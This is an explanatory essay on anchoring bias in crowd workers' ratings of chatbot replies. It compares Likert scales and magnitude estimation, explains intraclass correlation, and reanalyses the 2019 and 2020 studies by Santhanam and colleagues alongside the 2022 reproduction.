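# Anchoring bias in crowd workers' ratings of chatbot replies, and how to separate the effect of a number from that of a text

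## How crowd workers rate chatbot replies, and what an anchor is

Anchoring is the tendency of people who have just seen a number or other cue to give judgements closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, often with questions of fact or price. It matters to chatbot builders because much of their evidence about quality comes from crowd workers, who do short tasks for pay on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker reads a conversation and the replies that one or more programs produced, then scores the replies. Often the screen also shows something to compare them with, such as a reply written by a person, sometimes with a score. Any such cue may act as an anchor. A number is called a numerical anchor, and text without a number, such as an example of a good reply, is called a textual anchor.

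In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers rate chatbot replies. Workers who saw a human reply with a score of 100 gave higher ratings than those who did not. The reply and the score always appeared together, so the experiment could not show which of them raised the ratings.

### One rating task from start to finish

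*Augmenting Neural Response Generation with Context-Aware Topical Attention* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2018) includes a short exchange from the discussion site Reddit. One person writes that "sanctions are an act of war", and another asks why they think so. Several neural networks, all far weaker than current chatbots, generated the next reply. Seq2Seq, which reads the whole conversation as one string of words, answered that this is "an unpopular opinion" and so a bad thing to say. HRED, which encodes each turn and then the sequence of turns, produced "because the war isn't a war. it's a war." THRED, which adds words typical of the topic, gave a longer and vaguer reply about a theory that supports terrorism and a regime that differs from a government.

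Suppose a crowd worker gets these three replies in the task of Santhanam and colleagues, who used the same three types of model. The worker first gives consent and answers two questions, one about earlier studies of this kind and one about earlier conversations with chatbots. The instructions define a readable reply as easy to understand, fluent and grammatical, with no word repeated several times in a row. A coherent reply is relevant to the topic and context of the conversation. The worker then types one number for the readability of each reply and one for its coherence. Fifty conversations require 300 numbers, and the workers needed 57 minutes on average. The session ends with a few questions about age, education and preferred rating method.

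The HRED reply shows why researchers ask for two scores. It is short and grammatical, so its readability is fairly high. Its coherence is harder to judge, because it is on topic in that it is about war, but it contradicts itself and explains nothing. In Dziri and colleagues' study, five judges each gave one overall mark from Bad to Excellent. Four rated this reply Poor and one rated it Good, while marks for the Seq2Seq reply ranged from Poor to Excellent. The example is hand-picked, and the same judges agreed well across all the Reddit conversations, but it shows how much ratings can depend on personal standards.

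### Why researchers pay for ratings

For a time, researchers hoped to evaluate chatbots without human raters. They borrowed BLEU from machine translation, where it counts the word sequences a program's output shares with a human translation. For chatbots, they used the reply a person had given in the conversation, called the reference reply, and measured how many of its words the chatbot reproduced.

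A conversation, however, allows many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The human reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. The program's reply accepts enthusiastically and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the program's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

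Liu and colleagues then asked 25 volunteers to rate 100 replies from each of two collections on a scale of 1 to 5, and excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest. On Twitter conversations, the usual form of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On technical-help conversations the correlation was 0.12, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they split the judges randomly into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. A year later, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) reported even lower correlations for word overlap on 4,104 replies. People clearly shared a sense of quality that word counting missed, and researchers kept paying them for ratings.

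### Likert scales and magnitude estimation

The most common way to collect a rating is a Likert scale, which has a few fixed steps. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) used six, with 1 the lowest. A worker might give our three replies 5, 6 and 3 for readability. These numbers have an order, but the distances between them are not reliable. A 6 is not twice as readable as a 3, and the worker may see a larger difference between 3 and 4 than between 5 and 6. Some people also avoid the two ends of the scale, so one worker may give a 5 to a reply that another would give a 6.

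Magnitude estimation replaces the steps with an open-ended range of numbers. The worker sees a reference reply with a reference value, usually 100, and scores the other replies in proportion to it. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) gives the example that a text that seems twice as good as the reference gets double its value. In Santhanam and Shaikh's version, workers could enter any number from 0 to 999. The ratio between any two scores is meaningful, so a worker who scores one reply at 80 and another at 160 judges the second to be twice as good as the first.

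Because the ratios between scores matter in magnitude estimation, researchers usually take logarithms of the scores before analysing them. On a logarithmic scale, 50 is as far below 100 as 200 is above it. The method also needs a reference value, because without one the worker has no unit, and a 70 could be high praise from one person and a complaint from another. This reference value is a possible anchor, and it is part of the method's standard form.

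### How far raters agree

To measure agreement, most of these studies use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variation that interests the researcher, the differences between replies, by that variation plus the unwanted kinds. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum of four parts: an overall mean, the quality of the item, a constant offset that belongs to the rater, and noise. Let R be the variance between replies, B the variance of the raters' offsets and N the variance of the noise. Two forms of the ICC follow:

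consistency ICC = R / (R + N)

agreement ICC = R / (R + B + N)

The difference is easiest to see with three raters, one of whom always scores ten points higher than the others.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Reply B | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Reply C | 70 | 70 | 80 |

All three raters put the replies in the same order with the same gaps, so N is 0. The replies' average scores are ten points apart, so R is 100. The raters' own averages are 60, 60 and 70, so B is 33.3. Consistency is therefore 100/100, or 1.00, while agreement is 100/133.3, or 0.75. Santhanam and Shaikh also found agreement lower than consistency in real ratings of readability on the six-point scale, at 0.59 compared with 0.75.

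Which form matters depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that, for ratings of photographs, consistency is enough to pick out the highest and lowest, but selecting by a fixed cut-off requires raters who agree on the absolute numbers. Likewise, a researcher who only wants to know which of three chatbots is best can use a generous rater's scores, provided that this person rates all three.

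Both forms of the ICC also depend on how much the replies vary in quality. If they range from gibberish to excellent, R is large and the ICC is high even with careless raters, but the same raters will produce a low ICC if the replies are all about equally good. An ICC is therefore weak evidence of how careful the raters were unless the replies are comparable.

### Anchoring, and three explanations of it

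The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave an estimate. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

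Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. A worker who sees a reference value of 100 would start there, lower the rating for each fault in the reply, and end up too high. If so, people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no such effect of time. Two of the studies departed from the usual procedure by using a visual scale or a choice between two options, and in those two anchoring disappeared.

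Another explanation, the selective accessibility model, is that comparing something with the anchor brings to mind evidence consistent with the anchor, which then influences the estimate. For example, someone who has just considered whether a machine's reply is as good as a human one may notice the ways in which it is. The evidence for this model is also mixed. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues on failures to replicate one of its key results.

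According to the scale distortion account, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the object. After someone sees a large number, 60 seems smaller than it did before, so they need a higher number to express the same opinion. This effect should fade once people have made other judgements on the same scale, but in *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) anchoring appeared even after several such judgements.

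Whether anchored ratings can still be used to compare chatbots depends on which of these accounts is correct. If an anchor only changes how workers use the numbers, all the scores may rise while the order of the replies stays the same, so the comparison still holds. If it changes what workers notice, it changes their opinion of a reply, and the order may change too. The distinction also matters for separating the effect of a number from that of a text, because a model answer without a score can easily direct attention to some features of a reply but gives a worker no starting value to adjust from.

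The basic effect has held up well, with large exceptions. Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of 0.825 standard deviations of the judgements (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect stayed large after they allowed for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But about 94% of the variation between results came from something other than chance, so the average describes few individual studies. Effects were smaller or absent when the number was random, when people just happened to see it, when it measured something other than what they were judging, or when they had an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, found a moderate effect, weaker than in the early work.

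Random numbers, like those in the 1974 experiment, are among the weaker anchors. A reference value of 100 is relatively strong in most of these respects, since it is on the same dimension as the rating and workers are instructed to use it. It is therefore likely to influence ratings, but for the same reasons it is less obvious that the influence is a mistake.

### Higher ratings, closer ratings and better ratings

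An anchor can change the level of ratings, the agreement between raters, or both. For example, adding 20 points to every score in the table above raises the mean from 63.3 to 83.3 but leaves all the variances and both forms of the ICC unchanged. Liljequist and colleagues show that the same is true for adding any constant.

The same is true of a pull towards 100, if it is equally strong for everyone. If each rater moves halfway from the original score to 100, 50 becomes 75, 80 becomes 90, and the mean rises to 81.7. Scores are now closer together, both between raters and between replies. Every variance shrinks to a quarter of its size, so agreement is still 0.75. For the ICC to rise, the anchor has to shift scores less uniformly, for example by bringing the generous rater into line with the other two. If only rater 3's scores fell by ten points, agreement would rise from 0.75 to 1.00 and the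 mean would hardly move.

Novikova and colleagues got higher agreement among workers by changing the rating method. When workers judged the naturalness of computer-written sentences in a separate task, the ICC was 0.12 on a Likert scale, 0.27 with plain magnitude estimation, and 0.42 when workers also compared the outputs of several systems directly. Santhanam and colleagues asked whether the anchor itself might cause such gains.

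If they do, the ratings need not be more accurate. If every reply arrived with a score attached and all the workers copied it, both forms of the ICC would be 1.00, whether the scores came from an expert or from a random number generator (so long as they differed from one reply to the next). Unlike the share of African countries in the United Nations, the coherence of a chatbot's reply has no true value to check estimates against, so agreement between raters often has to stand in for accuracy.

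For the same reason, a cue that changes ratings is not always a source of bias. The wheel of fortune gave people no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had was an error. Workers can learn a good deal from a human reply, such as what two people discussing an unfamiliar subject were talking about. But the reply can also mislead them. A worker who has read that the first speaker would rather do something active may mark down the cheerful reply about the Turing film merely because it is different, repeating BLEU's mistake.

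The reference value is a more unusual case because magnitude estimation requires workers to rely on it. If the researcher changes it from 100 to 50, a worker who follows the instructions perfectly will halve every score. Bias would appear as a departure from that proportion, such as scores that fall by too little or replies that change rank when only the reference value has changed. A difference between ratings with and without a reference value is weaker evidence of bias, because workers without one had to invent their own unit.

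## Four rating methods compared in 2019, and the 2022 reproduction

Researchers began to question the reference value after crowd workers agreed more closely using RankME, a form of magnitude estimation, than using a Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh followed up on RankME a year later by comparing four rating methods. One group of workers saw human replies with the usual reference value of 100, and another saw the same replies with different numbers.

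### What changed between the Likert scale and RankME

Novikova and colleagues used the first 100 outputs from each of three programs that turn structured data into sentences. Three CrowdFlower workers judged each output for naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it), informativeness (whether it gives all the useful information in the data) and overall quality. The study compared a six-point Likert scale, plain magnitude estimation, and RankME, which adds a relative ranking of the programs' outputs. It tested each method both with all three qualities in a single task and with a separate task for each quality. The ICCs were as follows.

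| | Likert | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, single task | 0.07 | -0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality, single task | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness, single task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Naturalness, separate task | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality, separate task | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, separate task | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME's reputation comes from the separate tasks, where agreement on naturalness and quality rises at each step from left to right. In the single task, magnitude estimation made little difference to agreement on naturalness, and agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.59. The largest gain in agreement on quality came from splitting the ratings into separate tasks, which raised the Likert ICC from 0.02 to 0.41 without any reference value. A numbered reference therefore does not always raise agreement.

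Even the gains in the separate tasks have several possible causes. Compared with the Likert scale, plain magnitude estimation gives workers a finer scale, a reference sentence, a number for that sentence, and an instruction to think in ratios. The finer scale may let them express differences too small for a six-point scale. The sentence may give them a common standard, and the number may give them a common unit or pull their scores towards it. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as one with an open-ended scale and no reference, or one with a Likert scale and a reference sentence.

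The method also affected which program looked best. RankME put all three in a clear order of overall quality, while the Likert scale and plain magnitude estimation did not separate the top two. For naturalness, one program scored below the others on the Likert scale, but neither form of magnitude estimation showed a difference.

### Forty workers for each method

Santhanam and Shaikh moved the comparison to open-ended conversation. They drew 50 conversations at random from the Reddit collection, with replies from Seq2Seq, HRED and THRED and the reply a person had actually written. They then recruited four groups of 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with the platform's "Master" qualification, and gave each group one method:

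- Likert: a score from 1 to 6.
- Fixed reference: a score from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply with the value 100.
- Computed reference: the same, except that software calculated the value of the human reply.
- Best-worst ranking: the replies in order from best to worst.

For readability, the software used the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses counts of words, syllables and sentences. It is a poor guide to short replies. By the standard formula, "Yes" scores 121 and "Absolutely" scores about -133, although both are easy to read. For coherence, the software compared the reply's meaning with the conversation's and penalised dull wording. The formula as printed gives a distance, so a reply closer to the conversation gets a lower number. Santhanam and Shaikh do not list the values they displayed or explain how they converted them to a scale from 0 to 999.

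The table gives both forms of the ICC and, in the last row, the rank correlation between the readability and coherence scores.

| 2019 | Likert | Fixed reference | Computed reference | Best-worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
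| Readability with coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that magnitude estimation gives more reliable ratings than the other two methods. Their results support this throughout when the reference value is fixed. With a computed reference, ratings were more consistent than on the Likert scale for readability, but slightly less consistent for coherence. The only ICC value the paper marks as not statistically significant is the highest, 0.95. This is odd, because with the same number of raters and similar material, a higher ICC should pass the test more easily.

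These ICCs are high partly because they almost certainly describe the average of 40 workers, whereas the formulas in the previous section apply to one rater. Averaging k raters cancels some of their noise, so consistency becomes R / (R + N/k). Santhanam and Shaikh do not say which form they use, but the ICCs of their smaller groups point to the averaged one. If 40 workers reach 0.75 in that form, 25 should reach about 0.65 and 15 about 0.53. When they split the Likert group by time spent, the 25 faster workers had an ICC of 0.61 and the 15 slower ones 0.58. On this reading, an ICC of 0.75 for the whole group corresponds to only 0.07 for a single worker, and 0.95 corresponds to 0.32. With three workers per reply, ICCs should be much lower than those in the table.

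Workers with no experience of such studies agreed with each other more than those with some, but group size also complicates this result. With the fixed reference, the ICC for readability was 0.95 among 33 newcomers and 0.37 among seven experienced workers. Converted to the reliability of a single worker's ratings, these become 0.37 and 0.08. Newcomers in this sample therefore still agreed more, but the lower figure comes from only seven people.

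### Could anchoring explain the high correlations?

With either kind of reference, workers who found a reply readable also tended to find it coherent. The correlations between the two ratings were 0.79 and 0.77, compared with 0.10 on the Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh named anchoring on the reference value as one likely factor and left studying it for later work.

A pull towards 100 is not enough to explain the higher rank correlation between the two qualities. Like the ICC, a rank correlation does not change if every score moves the same fraction of the way to 100. Anchoring could raise it if the scores of some replies are pulled more strongly than others on both qualities. Alternatively, workers might form one overall impression of how a reply compares with the human one and type nearly the same number for both qualities. In that case the human reply would be responsible, and the number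 attached to it would hardly matter.

The computed reference values offer a rough check on the number's effect. The readability value came from word and syllable counts and the coherence value from similarity of meaning, so there is little reason to expect the two to be correlated. If workers followed these values closely, their readability and coherence scores should have been less correlated than those of workers who always saw 100. The correlation hardly differed between the two groups, which counts against the number as the main cause. But this check doesn't work if the researchers converted the scores to ranks within each conversation before calculating the correlation, because ranking removes any effect of a reference value that all the replies in a conversation share.

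RankME also gives little support to the idea that a numbered reference makes people merge all their judgements into one. Its closest equivalents to readability and coherence are naturalness and informativeness. When workers rated both in a single task, the correlation between them was 0.15 on the Likert scale, 0.03 with plain magnitude estimation and 0.09 with RankME. The correlation between informativeness and quality rose from 0.00 on the Likert scale to 0.48 with plain magnitude estimation and 0.55 with RankME, but the correlation between naturalness and quality fell.

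### The same human reply with a different number

The comparison between the fixed and computed references is the most useful part of the 2019 study for separating the effect of a number from that of a text. Both groups read the same human replies and scored chatbot replies to the same conversations. Only the value beside the human reply differed, so a systematic difference between their scores would be an effect of the number.

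Suppose workers give a chatbot reply 80 when the human reply has the value 100. In the other group, the software has given that human reply 50. Workers who follow the instructions exactly will enter 40. Workers who ignore the number will again enter 80. A score of 57 lies about halfway between these two on a logarithmic scale. For any reply, a number b can express the strength of the influence:

log(score with computed reference / score with fixed reference) = b × log(computed value / 100)

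If b is 1, scores change in full proportion to the number, and if b is 0, the number has no influence. An estimate of b would show how far workers use the number as a unit and how far they rely on their own idea of a good score. The software's scores correlated only weakly with the workers' ratings, at between -0.13 and 0.26. This helps because the computed values carried little information about quality that could have justified changing the ratings.

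Santhanam and Shaikh do not report this comparison. Their paper gives ICCs and correlations but no average scores, so a reader cannot tell whether a lower reference value produced lower ratings. *Towards Adapting Cognitive Architectures for Knowledgeable & Personalized Dialogue Systems*, Santhanam's 2021 doctoral dissertation, includes the same study, again with tables of ICCs and correlations. Its charts of average ratings come from the later experiment with and without an anchor.

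The ICCs can't be used to determine how strongly the number influenced the workers, because a changing reference value can raise or lower them. If only some workers rescale their scores to each conversation's reference value, the workers will agree less, which lowers the ICC. But if everyone rescales, two equally good replies might get 40 from all workers in a conversation with the value 50, and 120 in one with the value 150. This increases R, the variance between replies, and therefore raises the ICC. The drop in the ICC for readability from 0.95 with the fixed reference to 0.83 with the computed one is therefore compatible with either a strong or a weak influence of the number.

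Even with average scores, the comparison would only partly isolate the number's effect. A value that changes between conversations makes the task harder, and workers may trust an unusual value less than a round 100. More importantly, both groups always saw the human reply, so the difference between them can show the effect of the number when the text is present, but not the effect of the text.

### The 2022 reproduction

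Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues at Tilburg University repeated all four surveys in *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (2022). The study was part of ReproGen, a project in which researchers try to reproduce published evaluations of computer-written text. The team recruited native English speakers on the platform Prolific and built the surveys in Qualtrics. They collected 40 to 42 responses for each method, 163 in all.

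| 2022 | Likert | Fixed reference | Computed reference | Best-worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Readability, agreement | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Coherence, agreement | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Readability with coherence | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The consistency of Likert ratings rose to 0.90 for readability and 0.94 for coherence, and magnitude estimation lost its advantage over them. The gap between the fixed and computed references also closed. The two high correlations between readability and coherence fell to 0.06 and 0.24, while the other two barely changed.

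Braggaar and colleagues judged that their results generally replicate the original, and by their own list five of eight findings held up. For example, magnitude estimation still did better than best-worst ranking, and automatic scores were still almost unrelated to human ones. The three findings that did not hold up included magnitude estimation's advantage over Likert scales and the high correlations, the two results that had made anchoring a plausible explanation. If magnitude estimation produces no more agreement than a Likert scale, there is no extra agreement for anchoring to explain.

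The 2022 reproduction lists the finding about experience as a success, but group size is a problem here too. With the fixed reference, the ICC for readability was 0.87 for 35 newcomers and 0.75 for five experienced workers. Per worker, the ICC was 0.16 for newcomers and 0.38 for experienced workers, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

### Platform, workers or data?

The Likert ratings probably improved because of the people or the setting. A difference in data processing is an unlikely cause, since Likert scores need no transformation. The 2022 workers came from another platform, all had English as their first language, and took longer. The average time rose from 33 minutes in 2019 to 58 for the Likert survey, and from 32.5 to 49 for the best-worst survey. It rose less for magnitude estimation, from about 43 minutes to 55 with the fixed reference and 49 with the computed one.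 Agreement therefore rose most for the methods whose times rose most. Extra time may still not be the reason, because within the 2022 surveys people who took longer than average agreed no better than the rest, even after a correction for group size. Braggaar and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken breaks, or that the Qualtrics layout was slower to use.

Other differences in layout probably explain little. Qualtrics had no equivalent of the original drag-and-drop ranking, but that affected only the best-worst survey, whose results changed little. In *The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG*, the organisers Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2022) used the coefficient of variation to measure how far the two sets of ICCs differed relative to their size. It was about 22 for the Likert scale and between 7 and 10 for the other methods. The Likert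 figures were therefore the least stable, although two runs are too few to tell which was unusual.

The correlations may have fallen for a more specific reason, which is that the two studies processed the scores differently. Santhanam and Shaikh write that they put the magnitude estimation scores on a logarithmic scale, but Braggaar and colleagues found other changes in the shared data, apparently a conversion of the raw scores into ranks. Braggaar and colleagues could not reproduce the conversion, despite several attempts to contact the original researchers, so they analysed their own raw scores instead. The correlations fell sharply only for the two methods with this difference in processing. The correlation between readability and coherence went from 0.10 to 0.13 on the Likert scale and from 0.50 to 0.48 in best-worst ranking, so the new workers evidently did not see the relation between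 the two qualities very differently.

The 2019 table supports the guess about ranks. Workers who rank replies all assign the same set of ranks, so B, the variance of the raters' offsets, is zero, and agreement equals consistency. In 2019 the two were equal for best-worst ranking and, to two decimal places, for both kinds of magnitude estimation, even though workers could type anything from 0 to 999 in the latter. Taking logarithms would not remove the offsets, since a worker who doubles every score would still be a constant distance above the others. In the raw scores of 2022, agreement on readability with the fixed reference was 0.81 and consistency was 0.89, a gap one would expect when people use an open-ended scale in their own ways.

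If the original analysis did use ranks or something similar, it discarded the overall level of each worker's scores. An anchor of 100 should change that level, so the published ICCs for magnitude estimation would not show whether workers' scores shared a pull towards 100.

In an average of raw scores, a person whose scores run from 100 to 900 has far more influence than one whose scores stay between 60 and 120. Extreme scores may explain why the two studies agreed poorly on the readability of individual replies rated with the fixed reference. The correlation between the studies was 0.39 for each reply's average score but 0.66 for its most common score, which a few very large numbers do not affect. So the low 2022 correlations may understate the relation between readability and coherence, and the 2019 correlations may overstate it.

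The surveys also differed within each study. One conversation appeared twice in the original Likert survey and once in the best-worst survey. Braggaar and colleagues report that workers in both of these surveys judged four replies, including the human one, while workers given a reference scored only the three chatbot replies. The human reply was probably better than the others, so including it would widen the range of quality and raise the ICC. That would favour the Likert scale in both years and may explain some of its small lead in 2022. It also means that Likert workers read the same human text as workers given a reference, but as one more reply to score and without a number. Comparing Likert with magnitude estimation therefore does not isolate the effect of seeing that text.

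### What the public data could still show

The reproduction's data, code and survey files are on GitHub. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) link to the original study's data files from their code repository, *INLG eval*, but the 2022 data are the better starting point because the scores are still raw.

To test the explanation of the correlations, someone could take logarithms of the 2022 scores, or rank them within each conversation, and recalculate the correlation between readability and coherence. If it rose to about 0.8, the data processing would be enough to explain the 2019 result. If it stayed low, the two groups of workers would have differed, and the original question about anchoring would remain.

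The same files could give an estimate of b. In one survey, workers scored the chatbot replies next to a computed value for the human reply, and in the other they scored the same replies next to a fixed value of 100. An analyst could compare the logarithms of the scores in the two surveys and measure how much the difference changes with the computed value. Because this compares each conversation with itself, it doesn't matter that conversations with high computed values may contain easier or better replies. The analyst could also count how many workers typed the reference value itself, and check whether the three chatbot replies kept their order when the number changed.

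With about 40 people in each group, such an estimate would be imprecise, especially if the computed values are all close together. Novikova and colleagues have also published their ratings and task instructions, but these cannot provide the same test because no group saw a different reference value. None of the three studies included magnitude estimation without a reference. Santhanam and Shaikh planned to collect open-ended ratings with no reference value, and Santhanam and colleagues did so a year later.

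## The 2020 experiment: ratings with and without an anchor

Santhanam and Shaikh had suspected anchoring, so Santhanam and colleagues tested magnitude estimation with and without an anchor. Ratings averaged 14 points higher with the anchor in one version of the task and 8 points higher in the other. However, a few people account for much of the 14-point difference, and the workers without an anchor also had no unit for their scores.

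### Four groups and two kinds of screen

The 77 workers came from Mechanical Turk. All had its "Master" qualification, more than 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 80%. Their average age was about 35, two-thirds were men, and the largest groups described themselves as Indian (37) and White (27). The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

| | No anchor | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
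| Both questions on one screen | 18 | 22 |
| One question per screen | 18 | 19 |

Every worker rated 50 sets of three chatbot replies, each shown with the conversation. Workers in the anchor groups also saw a reply that a person had written on Reddit, labelled "standard response", with values of 100 for readability and coherence. The other workers saw neither the human reply nor the values.

The second factor was whether workers typed their readability and coherence scores on a joint screen or on separate screens. With separate screens, they scored one quality, clicked a button and then scored the other. Santhanam and colleagues took the idea of separating the scores from Novikova and colleagues, who had used separate tasks.

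They expected the anchor to raise ratings towards 100 and make workers agree more with each other, reasoning that both the number and the human text might orient people.

### Average ratings

The table gives the published averages. For separate screens, the paper plots the results for the two qualities in a chart and describes them as similar.

| | No anchor | Anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
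| Joint screen, all ratings | 58.92 | 72.94 | 14.02 |
| Joint screen, readability | 64.97 | 83.13 | 18.16 |
| Joint screen, coherence | 52.89 | 62.74 | 9.85 |
| Separate screens, all ratings | 61.25 | 69.02 | 7.77 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but the split between readability and coherence does not look like a simple pull towards 100. Coherence starts further from 100, so an equally strong pull should move it more. If every score went 30% of the way to 100, readability would rise to 75.5 and coherence to 67.0, and the gap between them would shrink from 12 points to 8.5, but in the experiment it grew to 20.

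The human reply may explain this. The three programs often wrote grammatical sentences, but many had little to do with the conversation. Compared with a human reply, workers may find such a reply almost as readable but much less coherent, and so give it about 83 for readability and 63 for coherence. If so, the workers used magnitude estimation as intended, and the text of the human reply affected their ratings at least as much as its number did. A general change of scale would also widen the gap, but by less. Multiplying all the no-anchor ratings by 1.24, which reproduces the overall rise, gives 80.4 for readability and 65.5 for coherence.

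Anchored workers also took longer, averaging 66 minutes compared with 55 on a joint screen and 55 compared with 51 on separate screens, or about 13 and 5 extra seconds per conversation. The replies in this collection average 14 words, so either difference is long enough to read one, and workers probably did not just glance at the 100. But the task allowed up to four hours, and a few long breaks could produce differences of this size.

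### Slow workers and the swapped group sizes

Santhanam and colleagues split the workers by whether they took less or more than the average time of 57 minutes. Among the slower workers, the average on a joint screen was 39.65 without the anchor and 72.35 with it. On separate screens, it was 58.75 without the anchor and 83 with it. They concluded that people who spend longer on the task "get anchored".

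The group sizes printed beside these averages can't be right. For the joint screen without an anchor, the paper lists 7 faster workers with an average of 71.19 and 11 slower ones with an average of 39.65. Those numbers give an overall average of

(7 × 71.19 + 11 × 39.65) / 18 = 51.92

but the published average is 58.92. With the sizes swapped, the result is

(11 × 71.19 + 7 × 39.65) / 18 = 58.92

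A later table on agreement in the same paper lists the sizes in this second order. The same swap reproduces the published averages for both groups with separate screens to within 0.01. The fourth group had 11 workers on each side, so a swap changes nothing. The next table is recalculated with the corrected sizes, shown in brackets.

| | No anchor | Anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint screen, faster workers | 71.19 (11) | 73.53 (11) | 2.34 |
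| Joint screen, slower workers | 39.65 (7) | 72.35 (11) | 32.70 |
| Separate screens, faster workers | 61.96 (14) | 64.02 (14) | 2.06 |
| Separate screens, slower workers | 58.75 (4) | 83.00 (5) | 24.25 |

The average of 83, which Santhanam and colleagues cite as evidence of a pull towards 100, therefore comes from five people, not fourteen. They warn that some of the groups with separate screens are small, but their warning is about the faster workers, 28 of whom actually had separate screens. The anchor made a difference of about two points for the study's 50 faster workers, and nearly all of the effect comes from the 27 slower ones.

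This doesn't mean that working slowly makes people easier to anchor, because the researchers measured time after the anchor had already affected it. Someone who would have finished in 50 minutes without a human reply to read might need 60 with one, and would then count as slow. The slower workers with an anchor may therefore differ from the slower workers without one, and random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the insufficient adjustment account, which predicts the opposite.

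On the joint screen, 39.65 is the unusual figure. Slower workers with the anchor gave about the same ratings as faster ones, while seven slower workers without it gave very low ratings. Much of the 14-point difference may therefore come from low ratings in the no-anchor group, whatever their cause, and not from the 100 raising the ratings of people who saw it.

### Five experienced workers

Dividing the workers by experience shows a similar pattern. Before the task, 22 of the 77 said they had evaluated conversational replies in an earlier study. On the joint screen, the five of these workers without an anchor averaged 38.36, and the four with one averaged 74.41. Santhanam and colleagues took this as evidence that experienced workers are more susceptible to anchoring, at least when both questions share a screen.

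They give no averages for the inexperienced workers on the joint screen, but these follow from the other figures. Without the anchor, the average of the remaining 13 people is

(18 × 58.92 − 5 × 38.36) / 13 = 66.8

and with it, the average of the remaining 18 is 72.6. The same subtraction gives the missing averages for experienced workers with separate screens. All four differences below are recalculations or rest partly on one.

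| Difference made by the anchor | No rating experience | Rating experience |
|---|---|---|
| Joint screen | 5.8 | 36.1 |
| Separate screens | 7.7 | 6.4 |

Three of the four differences are between 5.8 and 7.7 points. The fourth depends on nine people, especially the five without an anchor. If those five had scored like the other 13 in their group, the difference on the joint screen would have been about 6 points instead of 14. Some of them may be among the seven slow workers who averaged 39.65, but the paper does not report results by time and experience together.

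Excluding these five people also changes the comparison between the layouts. Santhanam and colleagues describe anchoring as slightly weaker with separate screens and propose studying that layout as a way to reduce it. Among workers without rating experience, however, the anchor made a slightly larger difference with separate screens.

The results on workers' earlier experience with chatbots seem to contain a labelling error. On the joint screen, workers who had talked to a chatbot in an earlier study averaged 80.40 with the anchor and 48.01 without it. For separate screens, the paper reports that workers without this experience averaged 70.74 with the anchor and 63.12 without it. But removing the experienced workers from the joint-screen groups leaves averages of 70.75 and 63.12. Two matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the averages reported for separate screens probably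 belong to the joint screen. If so, the text gives no numbers for its claim that chatbot experience had the opposite effect on separate screens.

### Workers or single ratings?

Santhanam and colleagues report that the anchor had a significant effect (p < 0.001), but the strength of this evidence depends on whether their test treated every rating as independent. The 77 workers produced 23,100 ratings, 300 each, and one worker's ratings are not independent because someone who tends to score low does so throughout. A test that ignores this will find almost any difference significant. Since the anchor varied between workers, an ordinary comparison should use one average per worker.

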